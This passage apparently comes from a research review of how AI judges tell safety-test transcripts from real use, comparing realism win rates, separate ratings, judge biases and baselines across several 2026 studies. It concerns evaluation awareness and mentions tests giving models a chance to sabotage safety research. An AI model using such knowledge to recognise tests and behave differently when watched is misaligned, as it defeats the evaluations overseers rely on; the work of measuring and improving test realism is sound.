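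Kissane and colleagues' results suggest it wouldn't. Their real transcripts included sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Sonnet sometimes labelled even those as tests when it rated transcripts separately. Kissane and colleagues don't seem to have replied to Menon publicly, but this is their best available answer.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested separate judgments on a much larger scale. Twelve AI judges classified 746 transcripts, ranging from short quiz questions to coding sessions, as tests or real use. Each judge answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. This is the share of test–real pairs in which the test got the more test-like score, with ties counted as half. Subtracting these figures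 from 1 gives implied realism win rates of 24% to 11%, so separate judgments are far from perfect on this more varied set.

The judges have biases too. In a smaller experiment, all six judges found transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Which model had written the real transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. The wording of the questions also mattered, and questions that worked well for one judge could work badly for another.

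The two methods sometimes agree. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute work on which the realism win rate builds, used both. When simulated sessions involved the same everyday tasks as the real ones, judges struggled to tell them apart under either method. The best judge identified the simulated session in 62% of comparisons. When the simulated sessions gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, judges usually identified them as tests under both methods.

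Souly and colleagues distinguish between a judge noticing a flaw in the simulation, such as a fake-looking file, and a judge finding the task itself suspicious. A real user could also make a suspicious request, so suspicion of the task can lead a judge to mistake real transcripts for tests.

That happened when Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other. Sonnet 4.5 rated the ones with harmful requests as the least realistic. A companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, found that the judge often cited harmful content even when it wrongly picked the real conversation as the test. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

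### What counts as a realistic score

A 50% win rate isn't necessarily the right target, since real transcripts may not win half their comparisons. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured the target by comparing ten real coding sessions with 30 others. The ten won only 43% of the time. The 90 tests, each based on one of those ten sessions, won 42%. That is about 1 point below the real sessions (95% confidence interval from 4 points below to 1.5 above), whereas a 50% target would have made the tests appear 8 points short.

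A baseline of real sessions doesn't rule out a careless judge, since choosing at random would give the tests and the real sessions the same win rate. Lim and Neo also included fully simulated tests, which won only 29% of their comparisons, so the judge could detect at least some fakes. Menon's comparisons had no real-versus-real baseline, but the separate ratings showed that the judges could tell the groups apart.

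The win rate also depends heavily on the judge. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had each model judge standard Petri tests of itself. The tests won 66% of comparisons with Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. A test can't be more realistic than real use, so the 66% reflects Haiku's judging more than the tests' realism.

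Ahlqvist and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and still found inconsistent results. One kind of simulated session beat real sessions in 13.6% of comparisons, slightly less often than a second kind, which did so in 15.8%. Yet the first kind won 59.2% of direct comparisons with the second. They suggest that realism may not be a single quality, so different features may decide different comparisons.

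Noise could explain much of this. The difference of 2.2 points is about one standard error if we treat the roughly 500 judgments of each kind as independent. The researchers also found 13 cycles in 250 sets of comparisons. In every cycle, the session that seemed to do better against the real transcript had won in one order and lost in the other.

They say a judge's ability to distinguish tests when asked is probably closer to an upper bound on evaluation awareness, since a model in a real test gets no such hint. Menon's result complicates this because Sonnet recognised fewer tests when comparing pairs than when rating items separately. The realism win rate can therefore underestimate what a model can notice.

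Menon leaves open which method better reflects the awareness that matters. One argument for separate ratings is that a model under test sees only its own conversation, without a real one to compare it to. Their main weakness is that the judge can be too suspicious. An evaluator can partly correct for this by rating tests and real transcripts separately, then counting how often a test gets the higher rating, as Menon did. Suppose a judge gives every test a 2, but also gives a 2 to four of ten real transcripts and a 9 to the other six. If ties count as half a win, the tests' win rate is 20%, which accounts for the real transcripts that the judge mistook for tests.

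This works only when the ratings are spread out. If the judge gives nearly every transcript a 2, most pairs tie and the win rate approaches 50% again, this time because the scale is too coarse. Kissane et al. and Menon recommend using several measures together.
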